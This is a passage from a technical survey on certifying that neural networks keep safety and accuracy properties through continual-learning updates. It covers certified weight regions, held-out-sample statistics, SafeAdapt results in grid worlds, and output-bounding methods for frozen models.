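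A certified box needs one margin of 1.2 points for any number of updates. This is a large advantage over repeated testing on the same examples, where the worst-case margin grows with the number of updates. The operator can also delete the examples once the box is certified.

The argument does not hold if the search used the same examples to set the box. A search over thousands of ranges can give a very wide range to any weight that happens not to matter on those examples, and averaging the worst cases over them would not show whether the weight matters on others.

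Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues ask for examples held out from training, and they warn that regions calculated without a correction for sample size may be unsound. But their printed algorithm calculates the region from the model's training data. Even a held-out sample is no longer independent of the region once the search has used it. The operator should therefore find the region with one sample and certify it with another. For a 95% accuracy requirement and 10,000 fresh examples, the certified accuracy on the second sample must be at least 96.2%.

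If the box fails, the operator will want to try a smaller one. To avoid correcting for multiple attempts, they can fix a series of boxes in advance, each containing the one before, then test them from the smallest upward until one fails and use the largest that passed. They can accept an unsafe box only if the smallest unsafe box in the series passes its test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening.

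An operator who uses several saved boxes at once does need the correction, which raises the margin from 1.2 to 1.6 points for ten boxes. Certifying several old tasks raises a similar problem, because five certificates with 95% confidence each guarantee only 75% confidence that all five hold. Certifying each at 99% raises the overall confidence to 95%. When Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues recalculate a box from stored examples, they draw 200 from each task, which gives a margin of 8.7 points even if the examples are fresh.

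Theory may eventually allow a single sample to do both jobs. In *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026) calculate how much the result of a training procedure could change if someone replaced one or more of its examples. If the result is stable, the model cannot have adapted too closely to its sample. Their main theorem uses this to bound the gap between a model's loss on its training data and its loss on the whole population, averaged over all the samples the procedure might have received. But an operator needs a bound for the worst model in one particular box, so using a second sample remains simpler.

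### Certificates for particular inputs

A certificate can also cover every input in a small region, such as all images that differ only slightly from a given one. Re-testing could never check them all. Pham and Sun (2024), in *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, try to preserve such certificates when a network learns new data. "Regression" here means a loss of correct behaviour after an update, as it does in software, and all their tests use classifiers.

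They first verify the old network and store the range that each neuron's output may take. During later training, they add a few inputs from the certified regions, labelled by the old network, and penalise outputs that leave the stored ranges. They then check the ranges again, layer by layer. If the certificate has failed, they try to verify the property from scratch. If that fails too, they adjust the network until the ranges hold.

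The adjustment usually changes a neuron's bias. Suppose a neuron's output must stay between 0 and 2, but its weighted inputs now add up to between 1.5 and 2.5. Any bias from −1.5 to −0.5 would work, and the method picks the midpoint, −1. If the weighted inputs ranged from 1 to 4, no bias could fit them into the permitted range, so the method would first have to relax the certificate or change the weights. The method may therefore fail to restore a property. Every certificate that remains is valid, but the method cannot guarantee in advance that a given update will preserve it.

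In their tests, the method kept all the verified properties, including 42 for networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Plain retraining kept 37 of those 42, and none of the 25 properties on MNIST. The added inputs alone preserved all but one of the properties across four datasets. Only one network needed its biases adjusted, which lowered its accuracy from 86.2% to 85.2%.

A longer test on MNIST shows that such a certificate may cover little. Pham and Sun verified that a network's answers were stable around 25 images of 0s and 1s, then trained it on the other digits, two at a time. All 25 certificates still held, but accuracy on the digits 2 to 7 fell to 0%. Average accuracy over all ten digits was 34.2%, and it reached 89.5% only when the researchers also kept a fifth of the old training data. An operator who wants the network to keep recognizing a digit has to certify that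 too.

### Listing every dangerous situation

There is no sampling error when the operator can list every case that matters. *SafeAdapt* applies certified boxes to networks that choose actions in small grid worlds. It lists every position in which some action could lead directly to harm, such as falling through a hole in the ice. The old task's specification requires the network to choose a safe action in each of these positions.

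The search needs a smooth version of this requirement, so it uses the total probability of the safe actions. If a position has two safe actions, their combined probability must exceed two thirds. At least one of them then has a probability above one third, and the unsafe actions together have less than one third, so the network's most probable action is safe. The condition is stricter than necessary, but meeting it throughout the box proves that every network in the box is safe.

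The table gives averages over ten runs on a four-by-four frozen lake, after training on a second lake with holes in different places.

| Method | Dangerous positions handled safely, old lake | Safe journeys, old lake | Success, old lake | Success, new lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 88% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| EWC | 94% | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| Certified box | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

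EWC handled 94% of the dangerous positions safely, but a single mistake on the usual route can make a whole run fail. The certificate did not guarantee that a network would reach the goal, and one of the ten networks with a certified box failed to reach it on the old lake.

That gap was larger in a second game, where the network collects safe apples and avoids poisoned ones. The certified box preserved safety completely, but total reward on the old task fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as with plain training. On larger lakes, performance on the new task also dropped slightly.

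The method requires a finite list of positions and a network that always takes its most probable action. It also checks only one step ahead, so the basic specification does not classify an action as unsafe for leading to a position from which harm is unavoidable.

### Where limits on the weights are not enough

For a language model that generates text, a limit on how far the weights move does not yet give a useful bound on behaviour. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) derives the relation that such a bound would need:

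$$|R(\theta) - R(\theta_{\text{old}})| \le K\,\lVert \theta - \theta_{\text{old}} \rVert$$

Here $R$ is the rate of unsafe answers and $K$ limits how quickly that rate can change as the weights move. The study does not estimate $K$, which could be large, and it does not treat the inequality as a safety certificate. If a model always picks its most probable next token, a tiny change in the weights can change one token and with it the rest of the answer, so there may be no finite $K$.

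If the permitted region of weights is too small to be useful, the operator can leave the old model unchanged and limit how far new outputs may differ from the old ones. Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez (2026), in *Reference-Tail Trust*, add learned corrections inside a frozen network and check each prediction before releasing it. For every class, the new probability must be at least $e^{-H}$ times the old one, where $H$ is a chosen limit. If $H$ is 0.1 and the old model gave a class a probability of 90%, the new probability is at least 81%, so that class is still the most probable. If the check fails, the system returns the old model's prediction.

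This guarantee needs no old data and holds for each input separately, including rare ones. It also preserves the old model's confident mistakes. Most tests used networks that classify items linked in a graph, such as papers that cite one another. On the main dataset, the corrections lowered the average loss by 0.0065 nats, and predictions took 1.42 times as long as with the old model alone.
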